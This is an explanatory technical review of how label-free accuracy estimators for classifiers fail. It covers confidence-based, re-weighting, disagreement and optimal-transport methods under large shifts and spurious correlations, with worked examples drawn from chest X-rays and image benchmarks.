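# How label-free accuracy estimates fail under large, spurious-correlation and adversarially chosen shifts

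## How can accuracy be estimated without labels, and what does each method assume?

Label-free accuracy estimation predicts how often a classifier will be right on new data when nobody has the correct answers for those data. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as chest X-rays with and without fluid around the lungs, or toxic and harmless online comments. Developers normally measure its accuracy on labelled examples (inputs with known correct answers) that they kept out of training. That measurement carries over to new inputs from the same distribution, but it may not carry over to X-rays from another hospital, and radiologists need time to label those. In other settings, the correct answer arrives months later or never. Unlabelled inputs are usually plentiful, however, and researchers have tried since at least 2004 to infer accuracy from them. Most of the estimators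 that later work uses for comparison come from papers published in 2021 and 2022.

A label-free estimator predicts the share of inputs in a new, unlabelled target dataset that a fixed classifier, f, gets right. The methods use much the same ingredients: f, the target data, and labelled source data from the distribution on which developers trained and validated f. An estimator does not have to improve f or identify which of its answers are wrong.

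Let pₛ(x, y) be the source distribution of inputs x and their labels y, and let pₜ(x) be the target distribution of inputs alone. We can estimate the first from labelled source data and the second from unlabelled target data, but we have no target labels from which to estimate pₜ(y | x), the probability of each label given a target input. Every estimator therefore relies on an assumption about pₜ(y | x), often an implicit one.

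### Estimates from the classifier's confidence

Most neural-network classifiers end in a softmax function, which turns the network's raw scores into one probability per class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence, c(x). Average confidence (AC) takes the mean confidence as the accuracy:

AC = mean of c(x) over the target data

The justification is calibration. A classifier is calibrated on a distribution if its predictions with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time, for every p:

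P( f(x) = y | c(x) = p ) = p

Average confidence (AC) estimates a classifier's accuracy as the mean of its confidence scores on unlabeled data. If the classifier is calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 predictions made at 90% confidence should be right. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) points out that a perfectly calibrated classifier's expected confidence equals its accuracy. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2024) proves that if calibration holds on the target data, AC is right on average and converges on the true accuracy as the sample grows. AC can also be accurate without perfect calibration, since overconfidence on some inputs may cancel underconfidence on others.

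Neural networks are often badly calibrated even on source data. According to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), calibration can worsen while classification error improves. The paper's remedy, temperature scaling, divides every raw score gᵢ by one number τ before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(gᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ/τ)

A τ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a τ below 1 sharpens them. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the predictions do too. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes how developers pick the τ that minimises the negative log-likelihood on validation data, which is the τ that makes the true labels most probable.

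Those validation data come from the source distribution, so temperature scaling corrects calibration there but doesn't guarantee it on the target. It often works reasonably well on the target anyway. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, tested a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, against re-collected and hand-drawn versions of the same classes. Temperature scaling cut AC's mean absolute error (the average gap between estimated and true accuracy) from 18.1 to 6.0 percentage points. But Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, found no conclusive improvement from temperature scaling on chest X-rays.

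Difference of confidences (DoC) starts from the measured source accuracy and lowers it by the fall in mean confidence. In the form that Flühmann and colleagues give:

DoC = source accuracy − (mean source confidence − mean target confidence)

(Garg and colleagues print the difference the wrong way round, so that a fall in confidence would lower the predicted error.) DoC equals AC minus the classifier's average overconfidence on source data, so it is exact when average overconfidence is the same on target data, even if the classifier is miscalibrated. Guillory and colleagues also use the fall in confidence as an input to a regression fitted on other shifts for which labels exist. That version instead assumes that accuracy falls with confidence on the new shift much as it did on the labeled shifts.

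Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, ignores the size of the confidences and counts how many clear a bar. It has two steps:

1. On source data, choose the threshold t so that the share of inputs with confidence below t equals the source error.
2. On target data, take the share of inputs with confidence at or above t as the accuracy.

A variant scores each input by negative entropy, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are over all classes, in place of confidence. Neither version requires that every prediction above the bar be right and every one below it wrong. The error of the estimate is

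ATC − true accuracy = (share wrong but above t) − (share right but below t)

and the choice of t makes the difference zero on source data. ATC stays exact on target data if the mistakes it accepts still balance the correct answers it rejects. A shift that produces confident mistakes tips that balance towards an overestimate.

### Estimates from re-weighted source data

Importance re-weighting takes a more classical route. It keeps the labelled source examples and counts each in proportion to how much more common its input has become:

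target error = mean over source data of w(x) · 1{ f(x) ≠ y }, with w(x) = pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)

Here 1{…} is 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 otherwise. If night-time photographs are three times as frequent in the target data as in the source data, each night-time source photograph counts three times. The formula is exact under covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, so pₜ(y | x) = pₛ(y | x). It also requires that every kind of target input occur somewhere in the source data, because reweighting cannot add missing examples.

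Label shift, which medical papers call prevalence shift, is the reverse case. The classes become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before, so pₜ(x | y) = pₛ(x | y). The right weight is then pₜ(y) / pₛ(y). Without target labels, analysts have to infer the new class frequencies from the classifier's outputs. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes estimating this density ratio as the most challenging step. Methods for estimating it exist, and Garg and colleagues cite a guarantee that holds when no class's input distribution is a mixture of the others'.

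Estimating pₜ(x) / pₛ(x) directly is infeasible for images, so in their experiments Garg and colleagues sort inputs into ten bins by confidence and re-weight the bins. This method instead assumes that accuracy within each bin stays constant, which makes it similar to AC and DoC. Accuracy estimation still depends on knowing the type of shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that research on performance estimation still relies mainly on strong assumptions about where the change originates.

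### Estimates from additional models

The disagreement estimate replaces the missing labels with a second model. A developer trains the same architecture again with a different random seed, runs both models on the target data, and takes the rate at which they differ as the error:

estimated error = share of target inputs with f(x) ≠ f′(x)

Two models' disagreement rate does not have to match their error rate. If both have error ε, their disagreement can be anywhere from 0, when they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, when they never err on the same input. Yet Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that it was close to ε on ordinary test data. For networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average error was 33.7%, and pairs that differed only in their random starting weights disagreed on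 30.7% of the test images.

Jiang and colleagues' explanation also relies on calibration, this time of the whole ensemble of models that the training procedure could produce. The ensemble's probability for a class is the share of those models that predict it. With two classes, inputs can be grouped by the share q of models that predict class 0. Within a group, two models drawn at random disagree on an input with probability 2q(1−q). If the ensemble is calibrated, a share q of the group's inputs belongs to class 0. A random model gets those inputs wrong with probability 1−q and the rest wrong with probability q, so its error is q(1−q) + (1−q)q = 2q(1−q). Disagreement and error are therefore equal for every q, and so they are equal overall. The theorem allows the test distribution to differ from the training distribution, but it requires the ensemble to be calibrated on the test distribution.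 Jiang and colleagues concede that verifying this without prior knowledge would take labelled test data, which the method is meant to avoid.

Agreement-on-the-line needs a collection of models and relaxes the demand that disagreement equal error. Earlier work had found that, on many benchmarks, the source and target accuracies of different models fall on a straight line once both pass through the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the agreement between pairs of neural networks tends to follow nearly the same line:

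Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b

Measuring agreement needs no labels, so an analyst can fit a and b to the second equation and insert them into the first. This procedure is called ALine-S. On CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected test set for CIFAR-10, the agreement line had slope 0.857 and intercept −0.205, which gives a predicted accuracy of 88.6% for a network with 95% source accuracy. The line through the actual accuracies had slope 0.842 and intercept −0.216, which gives 87.9%. A refinement, ALine-D, also uses each model's agreement with the others on target data and needs at least three models.

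Unlike the other methods, this one lets the analyst check whether the agreement points form a line. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, they did not (the fit explained only 23% of the variance), and accuracy did not follow a line either. The check confirms only that agreement is linear; that accuracy follows the same line is an unproven empirical regularity. The agreement and accuracy slopes matched only for neural networks, not for older model families such as random forests. Even among the strong fits, the two slopes for CIFAR-10.2 differed by a statistically significant amount.

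Projection norm, from Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, looks at a network's parameters instead of its outputs. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run f on the target data and treat its predictions as if they were labels.
2. Take a fresh copy of the pre-trained network from which f started and fine-tune it on those pseudo-labels, which gives parameters θ′.
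3. Fine-tune another copy on an equal number of source examples, which gives parameters θ, and compute the distance ‖θ − θ′‖₂.

A larger distance indicates a higher error. The reasoning is clearest in a linear model. Suppose the target inputs vary in directions in which the source inputs never did. The trained model gives those directions no weight, so its outputs and confidence stay the same however large the new variation becomes, even though the error grows. Retraining on the target inputs takes the new variation into account, so the distance grows too.

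To convert the distance into an accuracy estimate, Yu and colleagues fit a regression on shifts with known error, which assumes that the relation between distance and error also holds for the new shift. Their linear theory further assumes covariate shift. In practice, the method needs a thousand or more target inputs. It typically overpredicts the error under label shift, because the parameters move in response to any difference between the data sets, including differences that make the task easier.

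### A worked example

Suppose a hospital runs an X-ray classifier on ten new images. On source data, the classifier was right 85% of the time and had a mean confidence of 0.88. The ATC threshold is t = 0.70 because 15% of source images had a confidence below 0.70, which matches the classifier's 15% error rate. The hospital also runs a second model, trained with a different random seed, on the same ten images.

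| Image | Classifier's prediction | Confidence | Second model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fluid | 0.99 | fluid |
| 2 | clear | 0.97 | clear |
| 3 | fluid | 0.95 | fluid |
| 4 | fluid | 0.92 | fluid |
| 5 | clear | 0.88 | clear |
| 6 | fluid | 0.81 | clear |
| 7 | fluid | 0.74 | fluid |
| 8 | clear | 0.66 | fluid |
| 9 | fluid | 0.56 | clear |
| 10 | clear | 0.52 | fluid |

The confidences add up to 8.00, so AC is 80%. DoC is 85 − (88 − 80) = 77%. Seven images clear the threshold, so ATC gives 70%. The models differ on images 6, 8, 9 and 10, so the disagreement estimate is 40% error, or 60% accuracy. Ten images are far too few for a serious estimate, but a larger sample would not solve the main problem, which is that the calculation never uses what a radiologist would find in the images. The four estimates would be the same whether those findings showed the classifier to be right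 on all ten images or on none.

### Why some shift defeats every estimator

Garg and colleagues consider an analyst who knows the source distribution pₛ(x, y) and the target input distribution pₜ(x) exactly, as if from infinite data. Their Proposition 1 states that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if this knowledge, combined with any assumptions about the shift, leaves exactly one possible pₜ(y | x).

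Anyone who knows pₜ(y | x) can compute the accuracy. To show the converse, suppose two different versions of pₜ(y | x) both fit the available data. We can then build a classifier that predicts class 0 wherever the first version makes class 1 more likely than the second does, and class 1 wherever the first makes it less likely. This classifier's error is strictly higher under the first version than under the second. But any estimator must return the same number for both, because the available data are the same, so its estimate is wrong for at least one. It follows that no method works for every kind of shift without assumptions about the classifier (Corollary 1).

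A medical test makes a simple pair of cases. In the source population half the people are ill. The test is positive for 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, and the classifier predicts illness whenever the test is positive. It is right 80% of the time. A positive result means illness with probability 75%, and a negative one means health with probability 87.5%. Let the classifier report exactly these values as its confidence, so that it is perfectly calibrated on source data. Now 1,000 people arrive from a new population, and 360 test positive. Two explanations fit:

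| What changed | Ill among the 360 positives | Healthy among the 640 negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: fewer positives, each result means what it did before | 270 | 560 | 83% |
| Label shift: only 100 people are ill, the test behaves as before | 90 | 630 | 72% |

Without labels, the two populations are indistinguishable. AC gives 0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83% for both, as do DoC and re-weighting by pₜ(x) / pₛ(x). This estimate is exact under covariate shift but 11 points too high under label shift, where a positive result now indicates illness only 25% of the time. Re-weighting by class frequencies gives 72% for both, which is correct under label shift and 11 points too low under covariate shift. More unlabeled data would not help in choosing between the estimates, which requires either some labels or outside knowledge, such as a reason to think that the illness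 has become rarer.

Garg and colleagues use a similar example with two bell curves in place of the test. They state that covariate shift and label shift then imply different errors for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. If the classes are equally common in the source data, a cut-off midway between the curves has the same error under both shifts. The general result still holds despite this exception, because it concerns methods that have to work for any classifier.

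Flühmann and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of label shift by resampling chest X-rays so that the share of patients with fluid around the lungs, originally 38%, ranged from 5% to 95%. All the confidence-based estimators became less accurate as the share moved away from 38%. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports a related weakness in AC, whose error depended more on changes in the mix of predicted classes than the error of an alternative that uses the training data's class frequencies as its reference.

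The estimators can still be useful despite the impossibility result. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) explains that the result implies that anyone who relies on an estimator because it did well on past shifts is implicitly assuming that whatever condition made it work will also hold for the next shift.

### Kinds of shift, and the cost of an overestimate

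Covariate shift and label shift each hold one conditional distribution fixed. Under concept shift, in the terminology of Kivimäki and colleagues, the relation pₜ(y | x) itself changes, so that the same input calls for a different answer. Real changes seldom fit one definition neatly, and researchers also classify them by cause:

- A spurious feature is an input feature that predicts the label in the source data but need not do so elsewhere, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves mostly on images of sick patients.
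- Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups in the data, or the arrival of groups absent from training. A classifier of dogs may meet breeds it has never seen.
- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly on purpose so that the classifier gets it wrong.

None of these guarantees that an estimator fails. The outcome depends on whether the change breaks the particular condition on which the estimator relies.

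Whether an estimate is too high or too low matters as much as how far off it is. Suppose the hospital's classifier is right 80% of the time but the estimate is 60%. The hospital delays using it or pays for labels it didn't need, and those labels then reveal the mistake. If the accuracy is 60% and the estimate is 80%, the hospital deploys a classifier that is wrong for two patients in five and loses its main reason to collect the labels that would reveal the problem. Rosenfeld and Garg stress this asymmetry because deployment based on an optimistic estimate "can be costly or catastrophic". They find that earlier estimators usually overestimate accuracy, and do so by more as true accuracy falls. Instead of a best guess, they compute an upper bound on the error with the help of an adversarially trained second classifier.

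## How far off are the estimates when the shift is large?

The better label-free estimators are off by a few points on mild shifts but can be off by 50 points on large ones, where most of the errors are overestimates. Much of the evidence about the direction of the errors comes from Rosenfeld and Garg, who compared AC, DoC, ATC and confidence optimal transport (COT) on 11 image datasets. COT corrects AC using the class proportions in the source data.

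Each dataset has one source domain and several targets. Some targets are close to the source, such as a re-collected version of CIFAR-10. Others are far from it, as when a network trained on photographs has to classify sketches and clip art, or one trained on computer-rendered objects has to classify real ones. The benchmark also includes tissue slides from new hospitals, satellite images from later years, and kinds of animals and objects absent from training. Rosenfeld and Garg trained some networks on labelled source data alone and others with methods that also use the unlabelled target data. They applied temperature scaling before computing any estimate, so ordinary miscalibration on source data does not explain the results.

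Two of the training methods are domain-adversarial, meaning they push a network towards internal features from which a second network cannot distinguish source inputs from target inputs. The last column of the table gives the coverage for networks trained this way, and the other columns give the results for all other networks. Coverage is the share of shifts on which the true error did not exceed the predicted error.

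| Estimator | Coverage | Mean overestimate, where accuracy was overestimated | MAE | Coverage, domain-adversarial networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 10% | 11.9 points | 10.9 points | 3% |
| DoC | 17% | 12.4 points | 10.6 points | 2% |
| ATC (negative entropy) | 29% | 8.2 points | 6.7 points | 13% |
| COT | 26% | 8.6 points | 7.0 points | 17% |

These estimators are designed to give best guesses, not bounds. A best guess that was too high as often as too low would have a coverage of about 50%, but AC was too high on nine shifts in ten, and even ATC was too high on seven in ten. Coverage was lower still for domain-adversarial networks. This is plausibly because the training makes the network represent target inputs much like source inputs, so its outputs look normal even when its answers are wrong.

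The overestimates also grew as true accuracy fell, which the averages don't show. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern on corrupted CIFAR-100 images (small photographs in 100 classes), where AC and ATC did well while the true error stayed below 40% but often underpredicted larger errors. We would expect this pattern from an estimate that falls more slowly than true accuracy. Suppose source accuracy is 90% and the estimate falls half a point for every point of accuracy lost. If true accuracy drops to 70%, the estimate is 80%, or 10 points too high. If it drops to 30%, the estimate is 60%, or 30 points too high.

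If every shift followed one such rule, analysts could correct for it. Rosenfeld and Garg tested a correction on each of the eleven datasets after learning it from the other ten. Lowering ATC's estimates by a constant chosen for 95% coverage achieved 94.4%, but it raised the MAE from 6.7 to 15.0 points, and the remaining overestimates averaged 8.8 points. A constant chosen for 99% coverage achieved 97.8%, with an MAE of 30.9 points and remaining overestimates averaging 12.7. The correction makes the estimates much less informative on ordinary shifts and still misses some of the worst ones. More target data would hardly help, because the misses come from the shifts rather than from sampling noise.

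The errors were larger in some other experiments. Roschewitz and Glocker (*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, 2023) trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The MAE was 61 points for DoC, 50 for ATC and 35 for the disagreement estimate.

Comparing several estimators offers little protection, because they tend to fail together. Yu and colleagues fitted each one to the true error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images and compared the residuals. The residuals of AC and ATC had a correlation of 0.98, and those of the disagreement estimate correlated with both at about 0.85. Only the residuals of projection norm, which is based on model parameters instead of outputs, were almost unrelated to the rest.

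### Errors that leave the outputs unchanged

The linear model with which Yu and colleagues explain projection norm also shows how an error can escape every statistic of a classifier's outputs. Split each input into two parts, x₁ and x₂. In the source data, x₂ is always zero. In the target data, it varies with standard deviation σ. The true score depends on both parts:

true score = θ₁·x₁ + θ₂·x₂

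Many models fit the source data perfectly, since the weight on x₂ makes no difference there. Training picks the one with the smallest weights, which puts none on x₂. With enough source data to determine θ₁, the result is

model's score = θ₁·x₁

mean squared error on target data = σ²‖θ₂‖²

The error grows with σ, but σ appears nowhere in the model's score or in any confidence computed from it.

A two-class version gives concrete accuracies. Let the correct class be the sign of the true score, let all inputs follow normal distributions, and let θ₁ and θ₂ have the same length. The classifier makes no mistakes on source data. On target data its error is arctan(σ)/π:

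| σ | True accuracy | DoC and ATC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% |
| very large | about 50% | 100% |

Average confidence (AC) does not change with σ either. Comparing the model with a second one does not reveal the problem if the second model also puts no weight on x₂. Yu and colleagues simulated a similar case and found that test error rose with σ while confidence stayed flat. A linear version of projection norm tracked the error.

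Projection norm works in this example but not in general. If θ₂ were zero, the new variation would not affect the label and the classifier would remain perfect. The linear projection norm would be unchanged, however, because it depends only on the trained model and the target inputs. Projection norm helps to the extent that new variation usually brings new errors.

Real networks are nonlinear and seldom ignore a new kind of variation completely, so Yu and colleagues checked a linear approximation of a network trained on CIFAR-10. The network's representations of clean and corrupted images varied along similar main directions, about 200 of them, but the minor directions diverged. The linear projection norm computed from this approximation explained 91% of the variance in the real network's error across corruptions. This supports the linear model as a description of image corruptions, but not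 necessarily of other shifts.

### Predicted and true class proportions

A classifier's outputs do sometimes contain evidence of a failure that AC and ATC leave unused. Under a large shift, a network often assigns far too many inputs to a few classes. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, call the mismatch between predicted and true class proportions pseudo-label shift:

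pseudo-label shift = ½ · sum over classes of |predicted share − true share|

This is the smallest error rate that could produce the mismatch. If a classifier labels six of ten X-rays as showing fluid but only three do, at least three of its predictions are wrong.

The true class shares in the target data are unknown without labels, so COT assumes that they equal the shares in the source data. It assigns a label to every target input, choosing the labels that have the highest average predicted probability while matching the source shares overall. The estimated error is one minus that average. AC is the same calculation without the requirement to match the source shares, so every input gets the class with the highest predicted probability. COT's accuracy estimate can therefore never exceed AC's.

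In the worked example above, the classifier predicted fluid for six of the ten X-rays, and AC estimated 80% accuracy. Suppose that 30% of the source images show fluid. COT then has to relabel three of the six as clear, and it picks the three with the lowest confidence (0.56, 0.74 and 0.81). This raises the estimated number of errors from 2.00 to 3.22 and lowers the estimated accuracy to 68%. If three of the ten patients do have fluid, the accuracy cannot be above 70%, so AC's estimate was impossible. If six have it, because the new clinic treats sicker patients, COT's reduction is unjustified.

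When the class proportions are unchanged, COT's predicted error is at least half the pseudo-label shift (the distance between the predicted and true class proportions), however badly calibrated the classifier is. This is because the shift is at most the sum of AC's error estimate, which is the distance from the predicted classes to the classifier's probabilities, and COT's, which is the distance from those probabilities to the true proportions. AC's estimate is never larger than COT's, so the sum is at most twice COT's estimate.

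Lu and colleagues found that pseudo-label shift on corrupted CIFAR images correlated strongly with the errors of both AC and the disagreement estimate. COT had a lower MAE than AC on every benchmark they tried except a dataset of online comments, where class proportions did change. On corrupted CIFAR-100, COT's MAE was 2.1 points, against 10.8 for AC. On the online comments, COT overestimated the error, and its MAE was 4.7 points, against 1.5 for AC. They also report that on some shifts to unfamiliar kinds of objects, ATC predicted an error of about 10% when the true error was close to 100%. COT and a thresholded variant, COTT, avoided failures of that size.

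Yet COT overestimated accuracy on about three quarters of the shifts in Rosenfeld and Garg's benchmark. This is partly because pseudo-label shift gives only a lower bound on the error, since mistakes that cancel out don't change the predicted class proportions. For example, if cats and dogs are equally common, a classifier that calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat predicts the right proportions but has zero accuracy.

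### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that, for a large family of networks, a classifier's confidence eventually rises rather than falling towards chance as inputs move further from the training data. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input.

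Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Since there are finitely many regions, αx eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the score for class k is

fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ·x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed for that region. The lead of the top class over every other class grows in proportion to α, and the softmax turns an ever larger lead into a confidence that approaches 100%. The only condition is that no two classes have identical weights vₖ in the region. Temperature scaling does not help, because dividing the scores by a fixed τ postpones the rise without stopping it.

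The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Hein and colleagues had to multiply random noise by a median factor of 8.1 to reach 99.9% confidence, and most of the results were no longer valid images. On valid images from other datasets, confidence fell, but not nearly enough. The network classified 91% of its own test images correctly, with a mean confidence of 95%. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes, its mean confidence was 80%. AC would therefore give an accuracy estimate of 80%, and DoC 76%, although every answer is wrong. This case is extreme, since accuracy estimation normally assumes that the correct class is among the options, but it shows that confidence can stay high on inputs unrelated to the task.

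### Distrusting distant inputs

An obvious reply is that an estimator should not rely on confidence where the source data offer no support for it. Roschewitz and Glocker built a distance check on this idea. It uses a network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter its final layer, and works as follows:

1. Compute the embeddings of the training images.
2. For each source validation image, compute the average distance from its embedding to the 25 nearest training embeddings. Take the 99th percentile of these averages as the limit, either for the whole dataset or separately for each class.
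3. Count a target input as correct only if its confidence clears the ATC threshold and its distance is within the limit.

The check can also be combined with the disagreement estimate by counting an input as correct only if the two models agree on it and it lies within the limit. The check needs no labelled target data and can only lower the estimated accuracy. On unshifted data it lowers the estimate by at most about one percentage point, because about 1% of source inputs lie beyond the limit.

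Across 13 classification tasks and hundreds of models, the check with class-wise limits cut the MAE of ATC by a median of 30% and that of the disagreement estimate by 13%. The table shows selected results in percentage points.

| Shift | DoC | ATC | COT | ATC with distance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to a re-collected test set | 4.9 | 1.9 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| ImageNet to sketches | 19.3 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
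| ImageNet to photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong | 38.7 | 26.8 | 31.7 | 18.0 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 61.4 | 49.5 | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| Photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches (PACS) | 55.4 | 46.0 | 12.6 | 26.2 |
| Animals photographed by camera traps in new places | 8.1 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 9.1 |

The check reduces ATC's error most where that error is largest, and removes two thirds of it on house numbers. But errors of 16 to 26 points remain on the three largest shifts. Some of that may be underestimation, since the check counts every distant input as wrong. Roschewitz and Glocker note that this can make the estimate far too low on PACS. They argue that a low estimate that prompts an audit is better than a high one that misleads the user. That is a good reason to use the check as a warning, but it doesn't show that its estimates are accurate.

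The camera-trap result has a different cause. The check made ATC slightly worse there because some animals were missing from the source validation images, so those images were a poor guide to which distances were normal.

A more serious problem is that the check can miss inputs that the classifier gets wrong but that lie close to the source data. Distance in the embedding space reflects only the information the network has kept about an input. If earlier layers discard a new kind of variation, as the linear model above discards x₂, the embedding does not change and the check does not flag the input. On the four datasets with new subpopulations, the check removed only 8 to 20% of ATC's error.

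Hein and colleagues found something similar when they retrained their networks to give low confidence on noise and slightly altered noise. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%. But its mean confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other kinds of things, so the retraining did not lower confidence on inputs that resembled the training data.

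### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimators have reduced some of these errors, but there is little sign that they have removed the tendency to overestimate. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, still say that estimators often overestimate performance, "especially under large distribution shift". They cite this as a known weakness without measuring it again, and their method refines Rosenfeld and Garg's critic-based bound. The older estimators also remain the standard baselines, and *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses AC, DoC, ATC, projection norm and COT.

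Several newer methods build on the idea behind COT, that confident predictions are less reliable when they are concentrated in a few classes. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 measures on four image benchmarks. ATC and DoC did well on CIFAR-10 and corrupted ImageNet images, but with some network architectures they did worse on CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, and on ImageNet-3D, which tests changes related to three-dimensional structure. Measures that combine confidence with the spread of predictions over classes were more consistent. The best was the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities, which is large when predictions are both confident and varied.

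Deng and colleagues score each measure by R², the share of the variation in accuracy that it explains. R² reflects how well a measure tracks accuracy across test sets, but not whether the estimates are too high, so an estimator that was always 20 points too high would have a perfect R². Rewarding varied predictions also assumes that the true classes are varied, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the combined measures may work poorly when some classes are much more common than others.

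The size of the errors varies widely between applications. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, the alternative to AC that uses the training data's class frequencies had errors mostly below 10 points. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), standard versions of AC, DoC and ATC had average errors of about 39 to 53 points on brain data under natural shifts, and a newer method, MOVAL, had errors of 23 to 30 points.

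## What happens when a spurious feature stops predicting the label?

A classifier that relies on a spurious feature can stay confident after the feature has stopped predicting the label. Its confidence depends on how strongly an input's features point to a class, and that calculation doesn't change when one of the features becomes misleading. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a classifier trained to detect the fluid in chest X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) point out in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that such a classifier may fail on patients who have fluid but no tube. Detection matters most for these patients because their illness may be undiagnosed and untreated.

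Whether label-free estimates fall with accuracy depends largely on the other features. If the lung looks clearly diseased but the spurious feature, a chest tube, is missing, the two signals partly cancel out and the classifier's confidence drops. If the signs of disease are faint, they do little to offset the missing tube, and the classifier can be confidently wrong.

*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) proves an extreme version of this. It considers a classifier that combines a spurious feature with an invariant feature, meaning one whose relation to the label never changes. Suppose the invariant feature of some input carries no information about the label, and the two classes are equally common. The classifier's probability for class 1 is then

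P(class 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2βs))

where s is the value of the spurious feature and β is a constant of the classifier. Some value of s produces any confidence short of certainty. For example, s = 2.3/β gives 99%.

Relying more on a spurious feature can also raise confidence without improving accuracy, as Chen, Wei and colleagues showed in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020). In their simplest example, the classifier uses only a normally distributed feature that is unrelated to the label in the target data. Its accuracy is 50% whatever weight it gives the feature, but a larger weight pushes every score further from zero. If the scores are log-odds, AC is 68% when their standard deviation is 1 and 89% when it is 5.

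In the same paper, Chen, Wei and colleagues study self-training, in which developers continue to train a classifier on its own predictions for the target data. They prove that self-training stops the classifier from using the spurious feature if the original classifier is reasonably accurate on the target data and does not rely too heavily on the feature, and if the classes are well separated. Without such conditions, self-training can increase the feature's weight, even when the classifier's average uncertainty is low at the start, because most inputs are easy and a few ambiguous ones cause the increase. High confidence after self-training is therefore poor evidence that the adaptation worked.

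Medical researchers expect a similar effect in larger networks. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) argues that a model using clinically relevant features should be less confident than one using an easy shortcut, because the medical task is harder. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which deliberately biased training data made a model more overconfident, but does not predict exactly the same result for real shortcuts such as chest drains.

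### A model with two features

Garg and colleagues analysed a case in which ATC estimates accuracy correctly even though the classifier relies on a spurious feature. Each input has two features. The invariant feature always indicates the correct label, with a strength u that never falls below some minimum. The spurious feature is either +1 or −1 and agrees with the label on most source inputs. The classifier adds the two features with fixed weights, predicts the class from the sign of the total, and is more confident the further the total is from zero.

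A classifier that ignored the spurious feature would make no mistakes, but Garg and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training on limited data, or for a limited time, usually gives that feature some weight. Their theorem covers any classifier that gives the invariant feature a positive weight. If only the strength of the spurious correlation changes, even if the correlation reverses, ATC's estimate converges on the true accuracy as the source sample grows.

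The proof for a positive spurious weight has four steps:

1. When the features agree, both push towards the correct label, so the classifier is right and fairly confident.
2. All mistakes therefore occur on inputs where the features disagree.
3. ATC sets its threshold so that the number of source inputs below it equals the number of mistakes. The threshold has to lie below the confidence of every input with agreeing features, since otherwise too many inputs would fall below it. Among the inputs with disagreeing features, the share below the threshold thus equals the share of mistakes.
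4. A change in the correlation changes how many inputs have disagreeing features, but not what those inputs look like. The two shares remain equal.

Suppose u is uniform between 0.2 and 3. The score for the true label is u + 1 when the features agree and u − 1 when they disagree. The features agree on 90% of source inputs. The classifier is wrong when they disagree and u is below 1, which happens for 0.8/2.8 = 28.6% of the disagreeing inputs, so source accuracy is 97.1%. The ATC threshold on the absolute score is 0.4, because u − 1 also lies between −0.4 and 0.4 for 28.6% of the disagreeing inputs.

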